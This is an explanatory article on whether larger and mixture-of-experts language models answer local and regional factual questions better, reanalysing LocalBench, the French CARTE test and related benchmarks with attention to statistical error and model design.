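# Do larger and mixture-of-experts language models know more local and regional facts?

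## Model size, mixture-of-experts designs and local facts

A language model is a computer program that continues a text one token at a time. A token is a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. People now ask these programs all sorts of questions, including local ones such as a town's founding year, a county's median income or the name of a festival. Developers have improved their models partly by making them larger. Many have also adopted the mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, in which a model uses only a small part of what it stores to process each token. Published tests give conflicting results on whether either change helps models answer questions about particular places.

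### Parameters and what training puts in them

A model's parameters are the numbers that together hold what it has learned. They start out close to random, and developers then train the model on a very large body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 family of models on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

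*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a test of rare facts, asks for the founding year of Eliot, a town in Maine. A model learns the answer, 1810, only because it makes some sentence about Eliot easier to predict. This puts rare facts at a disadvantage. As Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a fact's average effect on the parameters is proportional to its frequency in the text. A fact that appears twice therefore has much less effect than one that appears ten thousand times, and later text may undo it. A model can also predict fairly well with a generic guess, such as a year around 1800 for a town in Maine, and that guess looks the same as an answer it has learned.

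Researchers test what a model's parameters hold with closed-book questions, which the model must answer without search or supplied documents. With web access, the score would partly measure the search engine, so Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker (2026) ran some models both with and without it in *LOCALBENCH*, a test on United States counties. A closed-book score also depends on how often the model declines to answer, because a model that declines often will score low whatever its parameters contain. Gao and colleagues therefore also report the answer rate, the share of questions that get a substantive answer.

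### One token in a mixture-of-experts layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. In each layer, an attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token separately. The feed-forward blocks typically hold a large share of a model's parameters, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*. In a dense model, each layer has one feed-forward block, and every token uses all of its parameters. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has many feed-forward blocks side by side, called experts, and a small component called a router.

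When a token reaches such a layer it has the form of a list of numbers, *x*. The router multiplies *x* by a matrix of its own and gets one score for each expert, which in the Qwen3 MoE models means 128 scores. It keeps the eight highest and turns them into weights that add up to one. The eight chosen experts then process *x*, while the other 120 do nothing. Finally the layer adds up the eight outputs according to their weights:

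*y* = *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*x*) + … + *g*₈*E*₈(*x*)

Here *E*₁(*x*) is the output of the first chosen expert and *g*₁ is its weight, and so on for the rest. The result *y* goes to the next layer, which has its own router and its own 128 experts. The largest Qwen3 model has 94 layers, so a single token passes through 752 of its 12,032 experts. The next token may go through quite different experts.

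No one assigns subjects such as geography or law to the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Training shapes the router and the experts together, and the work ends up divided in whatever way helped with prediction. The Qwen Team added a term to the training objective that balances the load across experts to encourage them to specialise, but the term does not specify what they should specialise in.

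An MoE model therefore has two sizes, the total parameters it stores and the active parameters it uses to process one token. The name Qwen3-235B-A22B includes both, with 235 billion total and 22 billion active. Since the model uses eight of its 128 experts, or one sixteenth, for each token, these figures imply that about 227 billion parameters belong to the experts, of which about 14 billion are active for any given token. The remaining 8 billion or so belong to the attention parts and other components that always run.

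The largest dense model in the family, Qwen3-32B, uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token. Qwen3-235B-A22B has about seven times as many parameters but uses about a third fewer for each token, which makes the design commercially attractive. The design reduces arithmetic but not memory use because, as Raschka points out, the hardware must still hold every expert, including those that a given token doesn't use. Developers have since made the active share even smaller. Qwen's later 397-billion-parameter model has only 17 billion active parameters, according to its model card.

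| Model | Design | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Dense | 4 billion | 4 billion | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 32 billion | 32 billion | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 30 billion | 3 billion | 10% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | MoE | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | MoE | 397 billion | 17 billion | 4% |

### Three comparisons in one claim

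The claim that larger and MoE models do better runs together three comparisons, and they could easily come out differently.

The simplest test of whether size helps is to compare a larger model with a smaller one of the same design, such as Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-4B. If the larger model answers more questions correctly, the scale gain is the rise in accuracy, in percentage points, for a stated increase in parameters. This comparison cannot show why size helps, because a dense model's capacity to store facts and its computation per token grow together. Comparing two MoE models may be no more informative about the cause, since total parameters rise about eightfold and active parameters about sevenfold between Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-235B-A22B.

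Another comparison is between an MoE model and a dense model with about the same number of active parameters, as is roughly the case for Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-4B. They do similar amounts of work per token, but the MoE model has more than seven times as many parameters in total. If it answers more questions about towns and counties correctly, then parameters that are inactive most of the time hold facts that the router can reach when they are needed. If the two models tie, either the extra experts hold little relevant knowledge or the router fails to select the experts that hold it.

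The remaining comparison is between models with about the same total number of parameters, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B. The MoE model uses roughly a tenth of the parameters on each token. If knowing a fact depends only on a model's capacity to store facts in its parameters, the two should score about the same. A higher score for the dense model would suggest that learning or recalling a fact also takes computation.

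Readers are most likely to see Qwen3-235B-A22B compared with Qwen3-32B, but these models differ in both total and active parameters. If the MoE model does better, an obvious explanation is that it has about seven times as many parameters in which to store facts, so the result would be weak evidence about MoE designs as such. A worse score could be due to its smaller active parameter count, its routing, or an unrelated difference in training.

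Differences in training complicate these comparisons, which depend on the models being otherwise alike. The Qwen3 models meet that condition in the first stage of training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* states that MoE models performed about as well as dense models trained on the same data, while using a fifth as many active parameters. The benchmarks mostly covered academic knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code. After the first stage, training differs by model size because the team trained its smaller models partly on the outputs of its larger ones.

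The assumption fails badly when models come from different developers. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, an MoE model, has 109 billion total parameters, of which 17 billion are active. Its base version scored 78.3% on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, while the base version of Qwen3-32B scored 83.6% with about a third of the total parameters. This doesn't show that adding parameters makes a model worse. Models of the same size can also differ in knowledge. Qwen reports "substantial gains in long-tail knowledge coverage" in the model card for a later version of Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has the same parameter counts as the earlier one.

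### Local facts and rare facts

Local knowledge consists of facts about a particular county, town or region, including its statistics, institutions, events and customs. Gao and colleagues define it broadly and divide it into physical, cognitive and relational knowledge. They class the share of residents who have lived in the same home for more than five years as physical, the share of cropland that farmers fertilise as cognitive, and the number of ballots cast in the 2020 election as relational. The sorting is debatable, but it shows that local knowledge covers much more than landmarks and famous residents. The researchers chose the county as their unit because it is the smallest American administrative area with consistently reported statistics.

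A long-tail fact is one that appears rarely in the training text. The name comes from the shape of the distribution, in which a few facts appear extremely often and most hardly ever appear. Badhe and colleagues consider rarity necessary but not sufficient for a useful definition, and they divide the long tail into linguistic, cultural, specialist and temporal kinds. Local facts can be of any kind, such as facts about a dialect word (linguistic), a village feast (cultural), a municipal by-law (specialist) or last month's council vote (temporal).

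Local facts and long-tail facts only partly overlap. The founding of Paris by a Celtic people, the Parisii, is a local fact that many books and web pages repeat. The research field of a little-cited computer scientist, which Li also asks about, is rare but not local. Many facts, like the founding year of Eliot, are both local and rare. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a multiple-choice test on the regions of France, shows the range within local knowledge. It includes questions on which forest in Brittany legend connects with Merlin's tomb (Brocéliande) and which industry was over-represented among mid-sized firms around the town of Oyonnax in 2011 (plastics).

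The distinction matters because much of the evidence on model size concerns rare facts in general. Results on obscure researchers, for example, should also apply to county questions if those are hard only because few documents state the answers, but might not if places pose some difficulty of their own.

Li and *CARTE* label questions by which or how many models answer them correctly, so the labels are only indirect evidence of how rare a fact is in the training text. Li assigns each question to one of seven levels of obscurity according to which of six reference models can answer it. The question about Eliot is at the fifth level because Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion parameters, gave the right year and Qwen3-235B-A22B did not. *CARTE* counts the Brocéliande question as easy because at least 80% of 32 models got it right.

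### Kinds of local question

Local questions also differ among themselves, and a larger model may help with some kinds more than others.

Names are usually the easiest local facts for models to learn. Almost any text about a bridge, a forest or a museum repeats its name, so even passing mentions help a model learn it. Dates get much less of this help, since most pages that mention a bridge have no reason to give its opening year. Li found that prominence improved accuracy much more for names than for dates. For the most prominent places and institutions, those with Wikipedia articles in at least 16 languages, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year 47% of the time. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Models can also easily make up a date, because any plausible four-digit number looks like an answer. Wrong answers reached 37% to 47% on questions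 about years, against less than 1% on questions about capitals.

Statistics are even harder for models to get right. A county's median household income may appear in one official table and a handful of pages copied from it, and the number changes the next year. Scoring adds to the difficulty, because Gao and colleagues accept a figure only if it is within 2% of the official value. For a county with a median income of $60,000, an answer of $58,000 is wrong. A model that has learned the approximate income level in the area gets no credit for it. The same model might do well when asked which of two counties has the higher unemployment rate, because approximate figures are often enough to answer that.

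Making a model larger does not give it facts about events that happened after its training text ends. If the text ends shortly after an event, it may contain little about that event. Gao and colleagues drew part of their test from local news of 2020 and 2021 and part from local discussion forums between January 2024 and March 2025. One of their sample questions asks which city programme was in its contract phase in Broomfield, Colorado, in March 2024.

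Customs include legends, festivals, food and regional turns of phrase. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues devote 544 of their 3,132 questions to culture and traditions, and another 220 to regional differences in language. Some of this material appears in tourist brochures, and some is passed on mostly by word of mouth. A custom rarely has a single correct description, so multiple-choice questions suit it better than free answers. This makes scores hard to compare across kinds of question. *CARTE* offers four substantive options and an "I don't know", so guessing blindly among the four scores about 25%, whereas a blind guess at a county's median income is almost never right.

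Gao and colleagues asked 13 models about American counties and found no consistent advantage for larger or mixture-of-experts models over smaller dense ones. In Li's test of 93 models of known size on many kinds of rare facts, however, accuracy rose steadily with total parameters.

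## LocalBench: a test on United States counties

Gao and colleagues posted their paper on LocalBench in November 2025, and it appeared with the same scores in the March 2026 proceedings of AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference. Their overall conclusion that language models know little about most American counties is convincing. The evidence for their claim about model size and design is much weaker, because it comes mainly from five models of one family.

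### How the researchers built and scored the test

The test has 14,782 questions about 526 counties in 49 states. Official statistics were the source for 6,120 of the questions. Gao and colleagues picked 34 indicators, most of them from the Census Bureau, and 180 counties, split equally among urban, suburban and rural, which works out to one question per indicator per county. Half of these ask for a figure, such as the number of public libraries in a county in 2022, and half ask how two counties compare.

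Another 4,662 questions come from local news and 4,000 from local Reddit forums. For each article or forum thread, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a question that had exactly one factual answer and made sense without the source. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers had trained on 473 hand-labelled examples, then checked the question against nine criteria, such as whether it was about the county. If a question failed, o3 could rewrite it up to three times, and about 95% of the candidates ended up in the test. A typical question asks what year a research programme began monitoring Sperry Glacier in Montana's Glacier National Park (2005).

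Some questions may be answerable without local knowledge. Gao and colleagues print their instructions to o3 in an appendix, and one of the example questions there is about a fungus linked to bird droppings that raised a public health concern in Honolulu. Anyone with some medical knowledge can name a likely fungus without knowing anything about Honolulu, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model has learned a local fact.

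Another copy of GPT-4o-mini judged the answers to non-numerical questions, which the researchers also call narrative. It received the question, a few sentences of context, the reference answer and the model's answer. Its verdicts agreed with those of human annotators in 96% of 200 sampled cases. Numerical answers instead counted as correct if they fell within the 2% tolerance.

The researchers tested 11 models. They list 13 because they count GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a second time with web search added. Six of the 11 come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have not disclosed the models' parameter counts. The other five are Qwen3 models. Each model answered every question three times, with a limit of 256 tokens per answer.

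### The Qwen3 scores

Only the Qwen3 models allow a direct comparison of scores with parameter counts.

| Model | Design | Total parameters | Active parameters | Narrative accuracy | Numerical accuracy | Answer rate on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 8 billion | 8 billion | 22.9% | 3.1% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Dense | 14 billion | 14 billion | 27.5% | 4.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 30 billion | 3 billion | 28.0% | 2.2% | 100.0% |
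| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 32 billion | 32 billion | 27.7% | 4.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | MoE | 235 billion | 22 billion | 27.3% | 6.6% | 77.0% |

Narrative accuracy rises by 4.6 points between 8 and 14 billion parameters, then stays between 27.3% and 28.0% in the larger models. Gao and colleagues conclude that gains taper off beyond 32 billion parameters and then reverse. They note that Qwen3-235B-A22B scores below the smaller MoE model and the dense models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and suggest that MoE designs may struggle to encode "spatial and contextual nuances". They also argue that the transformer itself is poorly suited to local knowledge, so adding parameters cannot solve the problem and developers should build geographic reasoning into their models.

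The figures support some of these claims better than others. The table clearly shows that the narrative scores stop rising. It takes a closer look to judge whether they fall again, whether the MoE design is the cause, and whether transformers are unsuited to the task.

### The gaps on narrative questions

The widest of the gaps in question is the 0.7 points between the two MoE models. A score on a test is an estimate, since a different set of questions about the same counties would have given a slightly different result. If the narrative score covers the 8,662 questions from news and Reddit, the usual formula for the standard error of a difference between two proportions gives

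√(0.273 × 0.727 / 8,662 + 0.280 × 0.720 / 8,662) ≈ 0.0068,

or about 0.7 percentage points. The gap is therefore roughly one standard error. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 30% of the time. The gaps to Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B are smaller still, at 0.4 and 0.2 points, which correspond to about 35 and 17 questions.

Gao and colleagues do not state whether the 3,060 comparisons between counties count as non-numerical questions. If they do, the number of non-numerical questions rises to 11,722 and the standard error falls to just under 0.6 points. Equally good models would still differ by this much in nearly a quarter of cases.

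The formula also doesn't account for the fact that both models answered the same questions. A more precise method uses only the questions that exactly one of them got right. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of question-by-question comparison. If the two MoE models disagreed in this way on 20% of the questions, the standard error would be about 0.5 points, and the gap would still not be statistically significant. It would reach the conventional threshold for significance only if they disagreed on fewer than about 11%.

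Clustering has the opposite effect, because questions about the same county or from the same newspaper tend to be easy or hard together, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, allowing for repeated answers to the same question can more than triple a naive standard error. The correction for counties could be smaller or larger, but it would make a gap of 0.7 points even less informative.

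Gao and colleagues ran paired tests, but their appendix reports only comparisons with GPT-4.1, not comparisons between Qwen3 models. It also gives 95% intervals for the narrative scores of the two MoE models, 26.7% to 31.3% for the larger and 27.4% to 31.0% for the smaller, which overlap almost completely. These intervals are oddly lopsided, with the larger model's score of 27.3% close to the bottom of its range. The simple formula for a 95% interval would give 26.4% to 28.2% for the larger model and 27.1% to 28.9% for the smaller, and these overlap too. The effect sizes in the appendix suggest the opposite order, with the larger MoE model very slightly closer to GPT-4.1.

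The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is another source of error. If it is wrong in 4% of cases, as in the sample that people checked, about 350 of its verdicts on each model are wrong. Most of these mistakes should affect both models alike and cancel out. But the MoE models differ by only about 61 questions, so a slight bias toward one model's phrasing could produce much of the gap.

The scores give no good reason to think that the largest model is worse, but they do limit how much better it could be. By the simple formula, the larger MoE model is somewhere between 2.0 points behind the smaller one and 0.6 points ahead. Even if the standard error tripled, its lead could hardly exceed 3.5 points. That would be a small gain for an almost eightfold increase in total parameters, and this limit is the strongest evidence in LocalBench against a steady gain from scale. By contrast, the gain from Qwen3-8B to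 Qwen3-14B is seven standard errors by the simple formula and would still be more than two if the standard error tripled.

### Size and design in the same five models

The claims about size and MoE designs both rest on Qwen3-235B-A22B, the only Qwen3 model in the test with more than 32 billion parameters. A disappointing score could be due to its size or its MoE design, and there is no dense Qwen3 model of that size to separate the two.

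The smaller MoE model offers a fairer test of the design. On narrative questions, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 28.0%, about the same as the dense Qwen3-32B (27.7%), which has a similar number of total parameters. It also beat the dense Qwen3-8B by 5.1 points, although the dense model uses more than twice as many parameters per token. These results show no sign that MoE designs have trouble encoding facts about places. The parameters that are inactive for most tokens seem to have helped, which fits the evidence from larger collections of models that total parameters are a good predictor of factual knowledge.

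In narrative accuracy, MoE models did about as well as dense models of the same total size, with much less computation. This result does not support the claim that MoE models fail at local questions.

### The numerical scores

The models rank differently on numerical questions. The largest scores highest of the five, at 6.6%, and the smaller MoE model scores lowest, at 2.2%. Gao and colleagues give 95% intervals of 5.0% to 8.2% and 1.2% to 3.2%, so this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Within each design, accuracy rises with size at every step, from 3.1% to 4.0% to 4.9% among the dense models and from 2.2% to 6.6% among the MoE models. The paper describes the limits of scaling as most acute for numerical questions. That description fits the low scores, since even the best Qwen3 model gets more than nine out of ten figures wrong, but not the rise in accuracy with size.

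Qwen3-235B-A22B's lead over Qwen3-32B is less secure. It is 1.7 points, or about 50 of the 3,060 questions, and the dense model's score of 4.9% is just below the larger model's interval. At about the same total size, the dense design seems to do better on numerical questions, since Qwen3-32B scored 4.9% and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 2.2%. This is the best evidence in the data that MoE models are worse at some local questions, but the larger MoE model's first place counts against a general rule.

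The meaning of the ranking depends on whether declined questions count as wrong. Qwen3-235B-A22B gave a substantive answer to only 77.0% of the numerical questions, while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B answered all of them. If declined questions count as wrong, the largest model was right on about 8.6% of the questions it attempted, against 4.9% for Qwen3-32B. Its lead would then understate what it knows, although it may also have skipped the hardest questions. If accuracy covers only attempted questions, the largest model's score over the whole set drops to about 5.1%, and its lead over Qwen3-32B nearly vanishes. The first reading is more likely because of the published intervals for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which got the same score. GPT-4o attempted only 39.8% of the questions and GPT-4.1 attempted all of them, yet their intervals are almost equally narrow. GPT-4o's would be much wider if it were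 based only on attempted questions.

Model size does not explain which models decline to answer. Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the five, had an answer rate of 75.2%, even lower than the largest model's.

A more serious problem with the lowest scores is that a model can get some numerical questions right by guessing sensibly. One of the 34 indicators is the median year in which homeowners in a county moved into their homes. The 2% tolerance is far too generous for years. Since 2% of 2010 is about 40, the rule, taken literally, would accept any year from about 1970 to 2050. If the numerical questions are spread evenly over the indicators, this one accounts for nearly 3% of them, so a model could score almost 3% by giving any plausible year. Other indicators also reward a sensible guess. Average household size varies little between counties, and 2.5 is correct wherever the true figure is between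 about 2.45 and 2.55. Zero is the correct change in apartment building permits between 2021 and 2022 for any county that issued none in either year.

A model may therefore score 2% or 3% without recalling any statistics. The larger MoE model leads the smaller one by 4.4 points, which is more than the question about moving years could account for alone, so the larger model must be doing something better. It may remember more figures, or it may make better estimates from what it knows about the region. The scores do not show which, and only remembering more figures would strictly be a gain in local knowledge.

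### The Gemini models

The six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not have published sizes, but their scores still matter for the argument.

| Configuration | Narrative accuracy | Numerical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 35.6% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 56.8% | 12.8% |
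| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 43.7% | 8.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 7.1% |

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the Gemini models, describes Pro and Flash as MoE transformers and places Flash among the smaller models of the series, but gives no parameter counts. The training text for both models ends in January 2025. On LocalBench, Pro beat Flash by 9.3 points on narrative questions and by 5.3 points on numerical ones. The narrative gap is about 12 standard errors by the simple formula, so no reasonable allowance for clustering would remove it.

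This pair is the nearest thing in LocalBench to a second comparison by size, and the larger model does better. However, without parameter counts, nobody outside Google can calculate the gain per parameter, and the two models differ in more than size. Google trained Flash by distillation, which means that it learned to reproduce a larger model's predictions for the next token. Google adopted this method to improve its smaller models, so it should have helped Flash. Still, Gao and colleagues' own results for Gemini are a clear counterexample to their statement that larger models "often underperform their smaller counterparts".

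Gemini 2.5 Pro, without search, answered nearly twice as many narrative questions correctly as the Qwen3 models, so their plateau near 28% comes from the models rather than the test. Their training text may have contained little American local news, or they may have needed far more parameters to retain it. The LocalBench results cannot show which explanation is correct.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4 points lower on narrative questions than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic has not disclosed the size of either model, so the drop may have nothing to do with scale, but it shows that a newer model is not always better at local questions.

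### Other differences among the models

The Qwen3 models also differ in their later training. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, three of the five in LocalBench (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B) were trained partly by distillation from Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. These smaller models may therefore answer more like large ones, which would narrow the differences in score.

Distillation is unlikely to explain much of the plateau, though. Its purpose was to teach the student models to reason and to switch reasoning on and off, and a student would learn facts about a Montana county only if its practice questions covered them. Neither Qwen3-32B nor Qwen3-235B-A22B was distilled, and they also tied on narrative questions.

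The scores suggest that the 256-token limit seldom stopped Qwen3 models from reaching an answer. The limit could have hurt them more than other models because, by default, they write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The Qwen Team allowed at least 32,768 tokens for this in its own tests. But the four larger Qwen3 models matched the reference answer word for word in about a fifth of cases, which an unfinished chain of reasoning could not have done, so they probably answered without reasoning first.

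Allowing more reasoning might have raised all the scores, but it probably would not have restored the larger models' advantage. The Qwen Team tested its models on INCLUDE, a set of questions on regional knowledge in 44 languages. Reasoning raised the score of Qwen3-8B by 5.3 points and that of the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B by 3.1.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives INCLUDE scores for the base versions of the same five models, before distillation. The scores rise with total parameters: 59.4% for Qwen3-8B, 64.6% for Qwen3-14B, 67.0% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 67.9% for Qwen3-32B and 73.5% for Qwen3-235B-A22B. Part of the increase may come from better knowledge of the languages. But the largest MoE model had no general difficulty with regional questions, and whatever lowered its LocalBench score was specific to that test's questions or to how the researchers asked them.

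The dates of the questions may reduce the measured gain from model size. Nearly half of the questions from news and forums come from Reddit threads, the latest of them from March 2025, and some threads may be more recent than the models' training text. Questions from such threads would narrow the gap in scores between large and small models. If none of the Qwen3 models could answer a third of the questions, a gain of 3 points on the rest would appear as a gain of 2 points overall.

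Dates affect comparisons between companies. The version of GPT-4o in the test dates from August 2024, so it cannot have learned from the last seven months of Reddit threads. Both Gemini models have a January 2025 cut-off, which covers most of that period. This difference alone may explain part of Gemini's lead over GPT-4o, but it cannot explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over Flash, which has the same cut-off.

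There is also evidence that recent threads did not lower the scores much. *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026), a follow-up with over 12,000 questions from the same kinds of source, found that models did better on open questions from social media than on those from edited news. We would more naturally expect the opposite if the models had been unable to answer most of the forum questions. But forum questions may be easier to guess. A breakdown of the Qwen3 scores by source and month would settle the matter, but LocalBench reports a single narrative score for each model.

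### The effect of web search

The LocalBench abstract states that web search raised Gemini's accuracy by 13.6 points and lowered that of the GPT models by 11.4. The GPT figure is correct for GPT-4.1, whose narrative accuracy fell from 47.0% to 35.6%. The Gemini figure does not match the change for any single model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5% without search and 56.8% with it, a gain of 4.3 points. The 13.6-point difference appears only when Gemini 2.5 Pro's score with search is compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 43.2%.

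Gao and colleagues seem to have made the same comparison for numerical questions. They report a gain of 5.3 points for Gemini, which is the difference between Pro with search and Flash without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.8% on these questions both with and without search. The published version has the same figures as the earlier one.

The mistake matters for the question of size because 9.3 of the 13.6 points that the paper attributes to search are the difference between a smaller and a larger Gemini model, both without search. More than two-thirds of the reported gain from search therefore comes from using the larger model.

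Search still raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on narrative questions by 4.3 points, well outside the margin of error. The fall in GPT-4.1's score is harder to explain. It answered every question without search but declined to answer 7.1% of them with search. Even if all of those were counted as correct, its score would be only 42.7%, so it must also have given wrong answers to questions that it could answer from its parameters. Gao and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences in how the two models' architectures handle retrieved text. But OpenAI and Google also use different search systems, which may have returned pages of very different quality.

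### The architectural explanation

Gao and colleagues reject the simplest explanation of the low scores, that the models never learned most of these facts. They write that the trouble with numbers points to a limit in how models are designed "rather than a lack of training data or parameter count". To show this, they would need to change the architecture while holding the training text constant, or the reverse, but LocalBench compares finished models whose training text is mostly secret. The paper also refers to routing failures in MoE models but reports no measurements of which experts the routers chose.

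The Gemini models' high scores are hard to reconcile with the explanation. If the transformer, or its MoE version, were the obstacle, it should limit Gemini too. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is an MoE transformer and has the best results of any model without search, on both narrative and numerical questions.

The content of the numerical questions supports the same conclusion. Ten of the 34 indicators concern businesses without employees, such as the number of these businesses in mining and oil extraction per 1,000 county residents in 2018. Another is an index of ethnic and linguistic diversity. Such figures are probably even rarer on the web than a county's median income, and some exist only once someone has divided one column of an official table by another. A model with an excellent grasp of maps and distances still could not give these figures unless the table was in its training data and it had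 retained the contents. Even a much larger model may fail to retain such rare facts.

When GPT-4.1 could use search, its accuracy on numerical questions rose from 6.2% to 15.5%, with no change to its architecture. So it had got at least some questions wrong because it lacked the figure. Most answers remained wrong, possibly because the search did not find the right table or the model misread it.

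Transformers may still handle space poorly. The comparisons between counties might reveal a weakness in reasoning that has little to do with memory, and Gao and colleagues may be right that models need help with such questions. But the follow-up by Gao and Thebault-Spieker fits better with an explanation based on training text. On questions from the news, models did better for urban areas than for rural ones, and the researchers describe the rural problem as a "poverty of data". On questions from social media the pattern reversed, and they attributed the weaker urban results to slang and the complexity of the conversations. If the problem were an architecture that could not represent places, there would be no obvious reason for models to do better on urban areas with one source and on rural areas with the other.

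## Regional benchmarks in other countries

LocalBench includes only five models of known size, all from one family. CARTE, the French test, includes 32, and larger models clearly do better on it. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 between size and accuracy, and a gain of about 28 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Larger models also do better on most tests from other countries, though the gains above about 8 billion parameters are much smaller. Larger models don't reliably close the gap between well-documented and poorly documented places, and some of their advantage comes from handling the test format or the language better.

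### Size and accuracy on the French regions

To build CARTE, the researchers gathered French documents from open-access institutional archives and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write 4,354 multiple-choice questions about them. Two volunteers checked a quarter of the questions and judged 89% of those correct. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then screened the rest, using the volunteers' verdicts as a guide. The final 3,132 questions cover the 13 regions of metropolitan France and some national matters, across 12 subjects from farming to transport.

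The 32 models have between 1.2 and 30 billion parameters, and all are open-weight, so anyone can download them. For each question, the researchers took the option letter to which a model gave the highest probability as its answer. Each model took the test three times, after zero, one and three solved examples, and the scores below are averages of the three runs unless stated otherwise.

A correlation of 0.64 means that size accounts for about 41% of the variation in accuracy. Much of the rest appears among models of nearly the same size. The French models Claire-7B and Luciole-8B have 6.9 and 8.1 billion parameters, yet Claire scored 21.4%, no better than guessing, and Luciole scored 70.8%. Luth, another French model, scored 48.9% with only 1.2 billion parameters. Size cannot explain these gaps, so they must come largely from training.

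Comparing models within a family removes many of these differences. The Luciole models scored 44.9% with 1 billion parameters, 70.8% with 8 billion and 75.6% with 23 billion. Meta's Llama 3 models scored 44.1%, 52.3% and 67.7% with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models scored 66.3% and 72.8% with 4 and 9 billion. Every increase in size raised the score, but by different amounts. For Luciole, the gain per tenfold increase in parameters was 33 points between the two smaller models and 11 points between the two larger ones. Some slowdown was inevitable, because Luciole-8B already got 98.3% of the easy questions right. No other family in the test has two models above 8 billion parameters that could confirm the slowdown.

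### Mixture-of-experts models in the regional tests

Only one of the 32 models, GLM-4.7-Flash from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has an MoE design. It has 30 billion total parameters, of which about 3 billion are active, and it scored 69.8%, three points below the dense Qwen3.5-9B. Based on the general trend, it would lead Qwen3.5-9B by about 15 points if accuracy followed total parameters, or trail it by about 13 if accuracy followed active parameters. The result fits neither prediction, and it is weak evidence about the design because dense models of similar size differ by far more than three points.

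Almeida Carneiro and colleagues also tested three models through their developers' online services. One of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, averaged 86.5%, slightly more than the full GLM-5.3 at 85.4%. The two were only about ten questions apart when the prompt had no solved examples, and the gap widened when it included them. On the hard questions, three examples lowered the full version's accuracy from 68.5% to 62.3%, while the Flash version lost about one point. Examples in a prompt cannot delete facts from a model's parameters, so the difference is weak evidence about which model has stored more facts. The paper also gives no parameter counts for the two models.

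Other tests include more closely matched models. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of mythological knowledge in 18 open models, includes two from the Qwen3.6 family: a dense model with 27 billion parameters and an MoE model with 35 billion in total and 3 billion active. It reports that their scores differ by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the MoE model uses about a ninth as many parameters on each token. However, scores in the study are low, which leaves less room for a difference to appear.

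Pei, Peng and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties*. They wrote open-ended questions about facts that appear in Cantonese or Bavarian Wikipedia articles but not in the introductions of the matching Mandarin or German articles. One question is how the Hiatamadl, an Alpine folk dance, got its name (from a song about a shepherd girl). OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an MoE model with about 20 billion total parameters, answered 15.7% of the Cantonese questions correctly closed-book, compared with 14.6% for the dense Llama 3.1 70B and 16.3% for the dense Qwen2.5 72B. With only 294 questions, these scores are practically equal. The MoE model may have had an advantage because it is newer than the other two and also judged all the answers. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that MoE models have particular trouble with obscure facts.

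The broadest comparison, *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026), tested roughly 80 models on questions from 13 language areas. It compared how much models gained or lost when the question was in the local language instead of English. MoE models did not differ consistently from dense models of similar size, and the paper drew no general conclusion about the MoE design.

### Two limits of CARTE

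CARTE's division into easy, medium and hard questions can be misleading. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues classed a question as hard if fewer than 40% of the 32 models answered it correctly without examples. The models' average score on the hard questions must therefore be below about 40%, whatever the questions are about. Since 28 of the models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, "hard" largely means hard for small models. This selection mostly explains the researchers' observation that no open model exceeds 41% on these questions, so the observation is not evidence that size stops helping.

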